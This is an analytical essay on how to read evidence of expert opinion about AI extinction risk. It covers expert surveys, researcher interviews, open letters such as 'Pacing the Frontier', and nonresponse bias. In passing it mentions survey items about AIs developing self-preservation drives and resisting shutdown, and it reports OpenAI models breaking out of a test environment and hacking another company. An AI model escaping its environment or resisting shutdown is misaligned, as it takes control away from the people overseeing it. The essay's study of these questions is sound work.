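Severin Field tried to find out what separates worried experts from unworried ones in the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Most of the safety researchers who answered came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. Participants rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements.

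The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People who held the first view tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who held the second tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

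Field concludes that experts hold one of two distinct worldviews, but the analysis shows only which statements go together, using correlations as low as 0.25. A smooth spread of opinion from one extreme to the other would produce the same clusters, so they don't show that people divide into two camps.

78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the main table), and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated. Neither statement mentions extinction or a probability.

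Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. It is one of the main reasons safety researchers give for expecting trouble. Only 21% of participants knew it well or fairly well. In the abstract, Field mistakenly describes this as the share who had *heard* of it. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little.

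The least worried participants were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people). Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

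The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The safety researchers probably produced much of that correlation, because they knew the vocabulary and were by far the most worried. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the safety group's published averages are multiples of one-seventh, so the group apparently had only seven people.

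People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the participants (51%) expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, although most of them didn't recognise the name for this argument. The quiz therefore partly measures who reads the safety community's writing. The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the rest, so a sceptic could equally attribute their worry to knowing too little about the technology.

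### The divide between laboratories and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 people. The interviews covered whether AI would automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations.

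Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. The interviewers didn't ask for a probability of extinction, so these answers can't go into the table above.

Most researchers at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. Company researchers regularly discussed these scenarios and said their leaders encouraged it. One academic said raising them at a university risks a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher believed academics feared for their funding.

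Participants gave several explanations for the divide between company researchers and academics. People at the companies had seen one objection after another fail as the models improved. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. Some company researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which would mean that part of the divide existed before they moved.

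Unequal access to evidence may widen the split. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models in-house if they can do AI research. Outsiders would then have to judge the risk without seeing the systems that matter most, relying on the testimony of people who chose to build them.

Field and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative, and larger samples give mixed results on whether academia and industry differ. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) drew on interviews with 97 AI researchers and found no big difference between the two groups in how they received arguments about AI risk. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, people in industry were more worried than people in academia. Neither result tests the divide properly, because "industry" includes many companies that have nothing to do with frontier models.

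### Does study produce concern, or does concern lead people to study?

The pattern in Field's survey has two obvious explanations. People who study the arguments may come to see that they are good, or people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to study it. The second explanation alone can account for a strong correlation.

Suppose 1,000 machine-learning students read the arguments for extinction risk and nobody changes their mind. A hundred of them already thought the risk was serious. If half of those go on to specialise in AI safety, along with 2% of the other 900, the field gains 68 specialists, of whom 50 (74%) think the risk is serious, compared with 10% of the whole class. A survey would find that the best-read people are the most worried, even though reading the arguments changed nobody's mind. Students who read the arguments carefully, found them weak and went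 into computer vision would not appear in a poll of safety researchers.

Some evidence suggests that hearing the arguments raises concern, at least among newcomers. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people estimated the risk before and after hearing Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make the case and respond to counterarguments. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. But there was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard.

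Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments had no clear relationship with concern. This is in some tension with Field's finding but doesn't refute it, because newcomers who thought the idea was silly presumably stayed away from a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Gates followed researchers for longer. In each interview, Gates presented reasons for concern and discussed them with the researcher. Five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed, and again there was no comparison group.

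The only randomised test comes from Field's survey, which assigned each participant one of three texts about the dangers of technology or a news article that did not discuss extinction or human-level AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and skimming an extract for that long hardly counts as study.

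The opposite explanation is that people's beliefs influence their choice of career. Gates found that people who expected human-level AI sooner were more interested in doing alignment research, which fits this explanation, as does the remark about "deep believers". This evidence is weaker, because none of these studies recorded what specialists believed before they specialised.

Studying AI risk probably makes people more concerned about it, and people who are already concerned are probably more likely to study it. Even clear proof that study produces concern wouldn't show that the concern is justified, since people who mostly hear one side of an argument tend to move towards it. The important question is whether people become more worried after working through the best arguments on both sides.

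Better data could separate the explanations. Researchers could ask new doctoral students for their estimates before they choose a specialty, then follow all of them for several years, including those who leave the field. If study produces concern, students who began unworried should grow more worried. If concern drives the choice of specialty, future specialists should be more worried than other students from the start, and doubters should drop out. A university could also randomly assign volunteers to a term-long course taught by both sides or to an unrelated course, then survey them a year later. For the divide between companies and universities, it would be most useful to compare the estimates of researchers who joined a frontier company with those of similar researchers who turned down an offer, both before and after the decision.

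## What does a list of signatures show?

The people who sign an open letter select themselves, and the total that newspapers report doesn't show what share of experts agree. Nobody outside the organising group knows how many people it approached, how many refused, or how many would have signed if they had heard about it in time. A thousand signatures could come from a field where almost everyone agrees with the letter or from one where few people do besides those who signed.

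### The Oregon Petition and Project Steve

In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organization run by the chemist Arthur Robinson, began mailing American scientists a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty. Signers also agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases would heat the atmosphere catastrophically. After a second round in 2007, the list passed 31,000 names. Opponents of climate policy have cited it ever since as evidence that scientists disagree.

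Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or medicine could sign the petition, so the list includes many doctors and mechanical engineers. The organisers classified 39 of the signers as climatologists. Skeptical Science estimated that 10.6 million Americans had earned an eligible degree since 1970, which would make the signers about 0.3% of those eligible. This makes the petition less impressive, but it doesn't show that the other 99.7% disagree, because most of them never saw it.

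The names were also less solid than they looked. In 2001 the magazine Scientific American took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field and managed to identify 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, and three didn't remember it. (One had died and five never replied.)

The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, made the same point with a parody. Creationists had been circulating a list of scientists who doubted Darwin, so in 2003 the centre started Project Steve, a list of scientists who accept evolution and are named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie. About 1% of Americans have such a name. The list has more than 1,400 signers, which suggests that roughly 140,000 scientists would sign if it were open to all names.

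Limiting the joke list to people named Steve is decent survey design, because a person's name has nothing to do with their opinion of evolution. The rule doesn't favour either side, whereas the doubters' list admitted only doubters. The list of Steves still doesn't show how many Steves read the text and declined to sign. Anderegg's ranking of climate researchers, which relied partly on signed statements, likewise could not include scientists who never put their position on record.

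### What the AI statements commit a signer to

Four statements account for most of the claims about what AI experts have signed.

| Statement | Who could sign | What a signer endorses | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Anyone | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not named |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | AI scientists and "other notable figures" | Making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority | Named, without a probability |
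| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Anyone | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support | Named in the preamble, among other concerns |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | Not named |

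The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised the March 2023 letter and eventually collected more than 30,000 names. Early versions of the list included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who had not signed. Signers included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Many news reports treated the letter as a warning about the end of humanity.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signers to ask why they had signed. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes a wide range of motives. Relatively few of the people they interviewed feared that AI would soon threaten humanity itself. Many were worried about how fast companies were racing to release products, and many signed to raise an alarm, though they didn't expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much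 if it did. The interviews cover only early signers who agreed to talk, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 30,000 had each motive. But they are enough to show that we can't count every signature as agreement that AI may kill everyone.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, avoided this problem in its May 2023 statement by naming extinction and almost nothing else. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the four, this statement is the best evidence that prominent researchers take extinction seriously. But it is about how much priority the risk should get, so a signature implies no particular probability. Signers also didn't have to agree on any policy, which helps explain why both people who build frontier AI and people who want to stop them signed.

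The October 2025 statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, was far more demanding. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did well over 100,000 other people, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not. The total is therefore very weak evidence of expert opinion, and anyone using the list for that purpose has to pick out the experts first. A signer could also support the ban for reasons other than extinction, since the preamble mentions the loss of jobs and civil liberties.

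The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* accepted that there is "a real risk" that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked for preparations in case the world needs to slow it. They did not give a probability for extinction or any other outcome. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause."

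Some of the coverage lost this distinction. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, but the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported a call for the slowdown itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described "America's AI architects" as converging on a consensus that progress may soon demand a slowdown. "May" is fair to the text, but "architects" and "consensus" are harder to defend, because the launch-day list includes a recruiter, an account executive who sells to the public sector and a content producer. All three are employees of frontier AI companies, as the organisers' title says, but their jobs don't suggest expertise on whether AI can escape human control.

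The signers' comments show how much people can disagree and still sign the same text. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected several in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's strategic futures team, doesn't know whether or when it will be necessary to slow AI down, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban" in the near future. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate is above 10%, also signed.

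Mowshowitz believes the organisers left the dangers vague on purpose and were right to, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI accepts that vagueness is the usual tradeoff for getting signatures, but thinks it wasn't worth it here. He considers "address emerging risks" the strongest reason the text gives for buying time, but thinks the phrase has two meanings. He suspects the public will take it to mean present-day problems, such as the OpenAI models that had just broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, while some signers mean machines that replace humanity.

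Both are right about how the wording works. Softening a statement brings in more signers but makes each signature weaker evidence of any one belief. Readers then fill in what the statement leaves out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that an earlier letter from AI company insiders would be a "Rorschach test", meaning that people's reactions would depend on what they already thought of the AI safety movement.

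### What share of eligible staff signed "Pacing the Frontier"?

Unlike the other three, the July 2026 statement was open only to employees of certain companies. Those companies' headcounts make it possible to calculate the share of eligible people who signed, but not the refusal rate.

The number of signers was 1,134 at launch on 28 July, 1,171 in the most often quoted version of the statement, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The companies' headcounts matter much more than these changes. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, counted signers on the evening of the launch by searching the web page for company names, then divided by the number of people on LinkedIn who listed each company as their employer. He got 4% overall.

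LinkedIn is a poor source for headcount. It listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, while Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, last updated on 16 July 2026, put the number at roughly 4,500. That figure may be out of date and too low, since Fortune (2026) had reported the same number in March, along with a plan to grow to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The true headcount in July was probably between 4,500 and 8,000, which means that between 4.4% and 7.8% of OpenAI's staff signed, compared with Trask's 3.3%.

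Trask's numerator and denominator for Google cover different groups. The denominator, 10,219, can only be Google DeepMind, since Google as a whole is many times larger, but the numerator includes signers from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in the cloud business. If those people were eligible, so was everyone else at Google. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, and Meta had about 79,000.

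| Who counts as eligible | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI, LinkedIn headcount | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI, lower headcount | 350 | 4,500 | 7.8% |
| Google DeepMind (signers from all of Google) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Narrow: these three labs, LinkedIn headcounts | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |
| Narrow: the same, with the lower OpenAI headcount | 1,095 | 20,286 | 5.4% |
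| Wide: Anthropic, OpenAI, all of Alphabet, all of Meta | 1,157 | about 285,000 | 0.4% |

(The last row adds the 62 Meta employees on the launch-day list. A few people at Microsoft and Amazon signed too, but Amazon employs more than 1.5 million people, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and adding them would be silly.)

An even narrower definition would count only people who do technical work on AI. The companies don't publish how many such people they employ. If half of Anthropic's staff do technical work, which is a guess, then at most about 20% of them signed, double the share for all staff. The actual share would be lower, because some of the company's signers work in sales and recruitment.

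The share of the industry that signed therefore ranges from 0.4% to about 5%, depending on who was eligible. None of these figures measures support. A Google engineer counts as a non-signer whether they never heard of the letter, feared missing a promotion, thought it was nonsense or found it too weak to sign. Recruitment was also uneven. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, and thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

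The difference between companies is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's share was several times Google DeepMind's, which may mean that its staff worry more. But The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the statement. It takes less courage to sign what your employer has endorsed. The organisers may also have known more people at Anthropic.

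Although the denominator is missing, we can compare two letters that went to the same workforce. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. It was an appeal to their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. "Pacing the Frontier" had 521 signers from those two companies on its launch day. Even if all 190 people who joined by 2 August worked at one of them, the total would be 711. The request for pacing tools therefore drew fewer of these employees than the letter about military contracts, even though it had OpenAI's blessing. Different organisers ran the two campaigns, so the comparison is at best a hint, but it is a reason not to treat four-figure totals as extraordinary.

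### What signatures do establish

A list of names can refute the claim that no serious researcher believes something. A few genuine signatures from qualified people are enough, even if the total number of experts is unknown. After May 2023, nobody could honestly say that only people who know nothing about AI worried about extinction.

A list of signatures also sets a minimum level of support. If 546 Anthropic employees sincerely signed a request for pacing tools, then at least 9.8% of the company supports it, based on the LinkedIn headcount. The true figure could be 10% or 95%. The minimum was useless for the Oregon Petition because it was so small compared with the pool, but it is more interesting for the staff of a single lab.

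People also learn each other's views from public signatures. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" because it helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers in a department privately want a way to slow down, and each believes the other 99 would laugh at the idea. Engineers who read a confidential survey would learn that 60 of the 100 agree. From a signed list, they would also learn which colleagues they can safely talk to, and that those colleagues know they are not alone.

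A public list of signatures can help a worried engineer find allies, which is an advantage over surveys. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24%, withheld their names from the public list, so their signatures raise the count but don't help in this way. People may also sign because respected colleagues have signed, which would make later names weaker evidence of independent judgment than the first ones.

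### How to make a petition informative

The easiest improvement is for organisers to publish whom they invited. For company employees, this would mean publishing counts instead of names, showing how many people at each company received the text, what kinds of job they had, and how many opened it, signed it or declined. The letter from 42 mathematicians to the president of the Royal Society is a partial model. The society publishes its list of Fellows, so anyone can work out how many were eligible, but the number who saw the letter would still be unknown.

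Organisers could also show invitees a rival statement alongside the request for pacing tools, saying that such tools would do more harm than good and written by people who believe it. Invitees could sign either or neither. If 300 of 1,000 signed the request and 20 signed the rival statement, those who signed neither would seem much less likely to be silent opponents than if 250 had signed the rival statement.

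The letters of July 2026 can't serve as such a pair, although Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) listed them as competing positions. Companies (235, by Willison's account) rather than individuals signed the open-weights letter of 24 July, which defended AI models that anyone can download. A person can also want both open models and a way to slow down, and OpenAI backed both letters.

A third improvement is to ask signers a few questions about their beliefs. Before signing, people would give their probability of extinction from AI by a stated date, a separate probability for disempowerment, and their view on whether development should slow this year. Organisers would publish only the distribution of answers. Readers could then easily see whether the typical signer thinks like Ball or like Carroll. A single question about motives on the pause letter would have prevented months of argument over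 what the signers meant.

Verified anonymous signing would help people who fear their employer, but it is hard to arrange. If one organisation both checks work email addresses and stores the signatures, a leak exposes every signer. Two organisations can split the work, with one checking employment and handing out single-use codes while the other accepts a code and a signature without seeing a name. They could still identify signers by comparing records. A cryptographic method called a blind signature prevents this by letting the first organisation approve each code without seeing it, as an official might stamp a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Even then, the employer may notice the verification email.

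Campaigners have an obvious reason to skip all of this, because a letter with 1,171 names makes a better headline if it doesn't also report 2,000 refusals. The first three measures would turn a petition into something close to a survey, which a group doesn't need if it only wants to prove that concern exists. But a group that wants to call its list a consensus should have to publish the refusals.

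### Would a costlier promise reveal more?

Most people risk little by signing a public letter, especially when their employer approves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained of the company leaders who signed "Pacing the Frontier": "It is their company. They could just stop." They can reply that competition keeps any one company from slowing alone, as the letter says. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October stock market filing as saying that the company will not pace development on its own. This is consistent with the letter its chief executive signed, but it also means that signing committed the company to very little.

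*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge to avoid this problem. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab made the same promise. The proposal names seven companies, including two in China, but doesn't set N or K. Organisers would verify every signer's name and employer but keep the names secret unless the condition was met. In the meantime, they would publish a running tally for each lab without naming the labs.

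A pledge to walk out only if others do suits researchers who think that quitting alone would achieve nothing, and they lose nothing if the others don't join. It also commits signers to something they personally control. Supporting a government programme requires nothing further of them, but someone who walks out could lose their salary or job, and foreign staff on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

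But signers lose pay only if the condition is met, so their expected loss depends on how likely that is. Suppose a researcher would lose six months' pay in a walkout and sees a 2% chance that it ever happens. The expected loss is 2% of six months, which is less than three working days' pay. The chance could easily be that low, because the condition requires enough people at every lab on the list. Mowshowitz found xAI, one of the seven, conspicuously missing from the signers of "Pacing the Frontier", and Chinese researchers would face risks of their own. Someone who is sure that one lab will never reach N can sign without expecting to lose anything and still look brave, at least until the tally approaches N at every lab. Signers could also break their promise if the condition were met.

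A low tally would be as ambiguous as a short list of signatures. It might show that researchers are reluctant to act, and so that the industry can't regulate itself, as the proposal suggests. It might also show that they think their own work is safe, that they can't afford six months without pay, or that they don't trust a website with a secret that could get them fired. The proposal says there is probably no zero-risk way to verify a work email address.

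The survey that the proposal plans as a first step may be worth more than the pledge. It is meant to find out which version of the pledge, if any, researchers would sign. It could also ask them how many colleagues would have to join before they would walk out, and how long they would stay out. The answers would separate people who would act if a tenth of their lab joined from people who would act only after everyone else had. A researcher who names a low threshold is accepting a real chance of having to walk out. Saying so in a survey is not the same as doing it, but the answers would show how much of the stated concern comes with any willingness to act, and organisers could report them as a share of the people asked.

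## Who answers surveys of AI researchers, and what could the missing answers change?

Survey teams know how many people they invited, so readers can work out how many didn't answer. Organisers of open letters seldom publish how many people they invited. In the two surveys behind the headlines of 5% and 3%, about 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part, and more than 90% of those a University College London (UCL) team emailed in 2024 never opened the questionnaire.

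The missing answers don't bias the results if the researchers who didn't respond hold similar views to those who did. Neither survey can test this directly, but there is some indirect evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how far the nonrespondents' views would have to differ to change the results much.

### How AI Impacts found its respondents

For their survey of 5 to 24 October 2023, Grace and colleagues looked for the contact details of everyone who had published in the previous year at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. Their 2022 survey used only NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered.

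(That is 14% of 20,000, while the published response rate is 15%. A rate of 15% implies about 18,500 people contacted, so the 20,000 may be a generous rounding, or some emails may never have arrived.)

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Researchers got an advance announcement, many reminders, and $50 for taking part. Grace estimates the payments totaled about $100,000.

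Each of these steps targets a different kind of bias. An email about human extinction would attract people who worry about it and put off people who find the idea silly, so the team kept the topic vague. Payment gives people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer, and reminders prompt people who meant to reply but forgot.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. This comparison is a fair defence of how the team ran the survey, but it is not evidence of what the other 85% think.

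### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Worried researchers could be overrepresented if they were more likely than others to open the survey, to continue after seeing the questions, or to answer the questions about extinction. The data nearly rule out the third possibility. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question.

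Grace also considers a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the second extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

About 15% of the people who looked at the questions, roughly 490, left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Among respondents, about 40% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad (38% to 51%, depending on the wording). If all 490 left because they thought the subject was nonsense, counting them as unworried would lower that 40% to 34%.

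The roughly 15,000 people who never looked at a question matter far more. Grace and colleagues looked up demographic details for many of them and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, with two notable exceptions. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia took part at 84% of the base rate, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for the lower participation of people who had studied in Asia would make the field look more worried, which is the opposite of what critics of the survey suspect.

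The shortage of women among respondents can't have changed the result much, because only about one in ten of the researchers invited were women. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women were worried, the survey result would be 38.7% instead of the correct 38%.

However, a sample can match the field on demographics such as gender and country and still misrepresent researchers' opinions. Two men with degrees from the same university can disagree completely about extinction, and the one who finds the future of AI more interesting may be more likely to open the survey email.

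The best evidence on whether interest in the subject skewed the results comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The answers ran from "very little" to "a great deal" (the topic had been a particular interest). Grace looked only at the people who chose "very little" or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times at most), who are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of passion for the subject. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

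Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". Nearly everyone who works on AI safety would have chosen it, so safety researchers can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample. Even if everyone who chose it was worried and we excluded them all, the share of worried respondents would drop only from 40% to 33%.

This convincingly answers the charge that safety campaigners flooded the survey. Grace gives other comparisons that support the same conclusion. The median was no lower in 2016, when a somewhat larger share of people responded, and it hardly changed when the team expanded from two venues to six. The team also tried different logos and affiliations on the invitation and got similar response rates. But these comparisons would not reveal a bias that was present in every year and at every venue, and none of them accounts for sceptics who had thought about the subject and did not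 respond.

### The researchers who stayed away

Thomas Dietterich, one such sceptic, declined to take part because of what he saw as a "doomer" perspective. He told Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that once a respondent grants that assumption, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

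He also said that the questions were like those of previous years, so he could tell what the survey was about despite the vague invitation. Grace accepts that some recipients recognise the organisers or the survey, or follow the links to earlier rounds, but doubts that many do. In reply to the complaint about perspective, she points out that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She has also defended asking about extinction, telling Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see it as a concern and that at least one survey should find out.

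Grace knows of a few people who refused for Dietterich's kind of reason. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high. Even if that figure is right, these refusals alone don't change the result much. They would amount to 8.5% of everyone invited, more than half as many people as took the survey. But if none of them were worried and the other non-respondents were as likely to be worried as the respondents, the true share of worried researchers would be 37% instead of 40%.

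That conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, and the results can be biased even if nobody refuses on principle. One researcher might see "the future of AI progress" in the subject line and click out of curiosity, while another deletes the email out of boredom, without either making a decision about extinction risk. If researchers who are curious about the future of AI also tend to be more worried about it, the survey will still overstate how worried researchers are.

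Busy people who ignore their invitations, as Margaret Mitchell did, could bias the results in a different way. She suspects that people who get less email or are keen to have their voices heard answer more often, which would make the sample too junior. The $50 payment probably adds to this skew, since it is worth more to a doctoral student than to a chief scientist. Junior researchers may worry more or less than senior ones, so the bias could go in either direction.

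Mitchell also objected to who was invited. The six venues didn't include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish only there weren't invited, so the response rate doesn't count them and reminders couldn't have reached them. Results were similar with two venues and with six, but that is only mildly reassuring because the four added venues were technical, like the first two.

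Researchers who object to the survey don't always refuse to take it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, but his answers are in the data. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Other selection effects influence who becomes an AI researcher in the first place. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful could be more or less worried than average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that choice of career could bias AI researchers towards low estimates of the danger. This seems plausible,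 since people who expect a technology to kill everyone are presumably less keen to build it. These effects don't make surveys less accurate about what AI researchers think, but they are a reason to hesitate before treating the field's opinion as neutral.

### Why the UCL response rate is both 7.6% and 4%

O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 papers on AI that researchers had posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team picked 99,516 of them at random. The team sent each person an email and two reminders, and offered no payment. The survey stayed open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

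| Stage | People | Share of those emailed |
|---|---|---|
| The team sent an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace reports 4% for the same survey, which counts only the people in the final dataset. Both figures are correct, but the 4% figure is more useful because the published percentages are based on those 4,260 people. The 3% who named existential risk are about 110 of the 3,718 people who wrote something.

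Grace's comparison of 4% with her own 15% is a little unfair, though, because her 15% includes people who answered at least one question and then gave up. If we count everyone who began, including those who only looked at the questions, the response rates were about 17.6% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for UCL. If we count only people who finished, they were about 14% and 5.3%. On either measure, AI Impacts' response rate was two to three times UCL's.

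Of those who started the UCL survey, 30% never finished, compared with about 19% of those who looked at the AI Impacts questions. The UCL team then dropped 1,058 completed questionnaires, a fifth of the total, because the respondents had not clicked "yes" on the consent form.

Grace also complains that the UCL team doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and that its choice of population wasn't transparent. The first complaint is mostly right. O'Donovan and colleagues did try to reduce nonresponse by sending two reminders, but they describe no comparison between respondents and non-respondents like the one AI Impacts made. The second complaint is too harsh on the 2026 paper, which gives the subject categories, the dates, and the number of authors in the pool. The paper also describes the survey as a convenience sample, meaning it relies on whoever was easy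 to reach and willing to answer.

The response rate isn't unusual. Bao and colleagues, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists using a similar sampling approach, got 8%. They wrote only to each paper's corresponding author, who handles enquiries, while UCL wrote to every author.

The direction of any bias in the UCL survey is hard to guess. It offered no payment, so interest in the social effects of AI may have been what led some people to answer, and they might be especially likely to name misinformation or jobs as their greatest worry. The survey was also available only in English, and 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China. In the AI Impacts survey, people with Asian undergraduate degrees were more worried and less likely to answer. If the same is true of the authors UCL emailed, its survey somewhat understates concern about extinction.

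UCL's larger sample doesn't make up for any of this. With 3,718 answers, random variation in who answered could move a result of 3% by about half a percentage point in either direction. Ten times as many answers would reduce that error to less than a fifth of a point, but would not reduce the bias if one kind of researcher is more likely to reply.

### How strong would the bias have to be?

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others answer a survey, the organisers receive 60 answers from worried researchers and 80 from the rest. They then report that 43% of researchers are worried, although the true figure is 20%.

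The same reasoning works in reverse. Let *p* be the true share of worried researchers, and suppose they are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. The share of worried people among the respondents, *s*, is then

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for the true share gives

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

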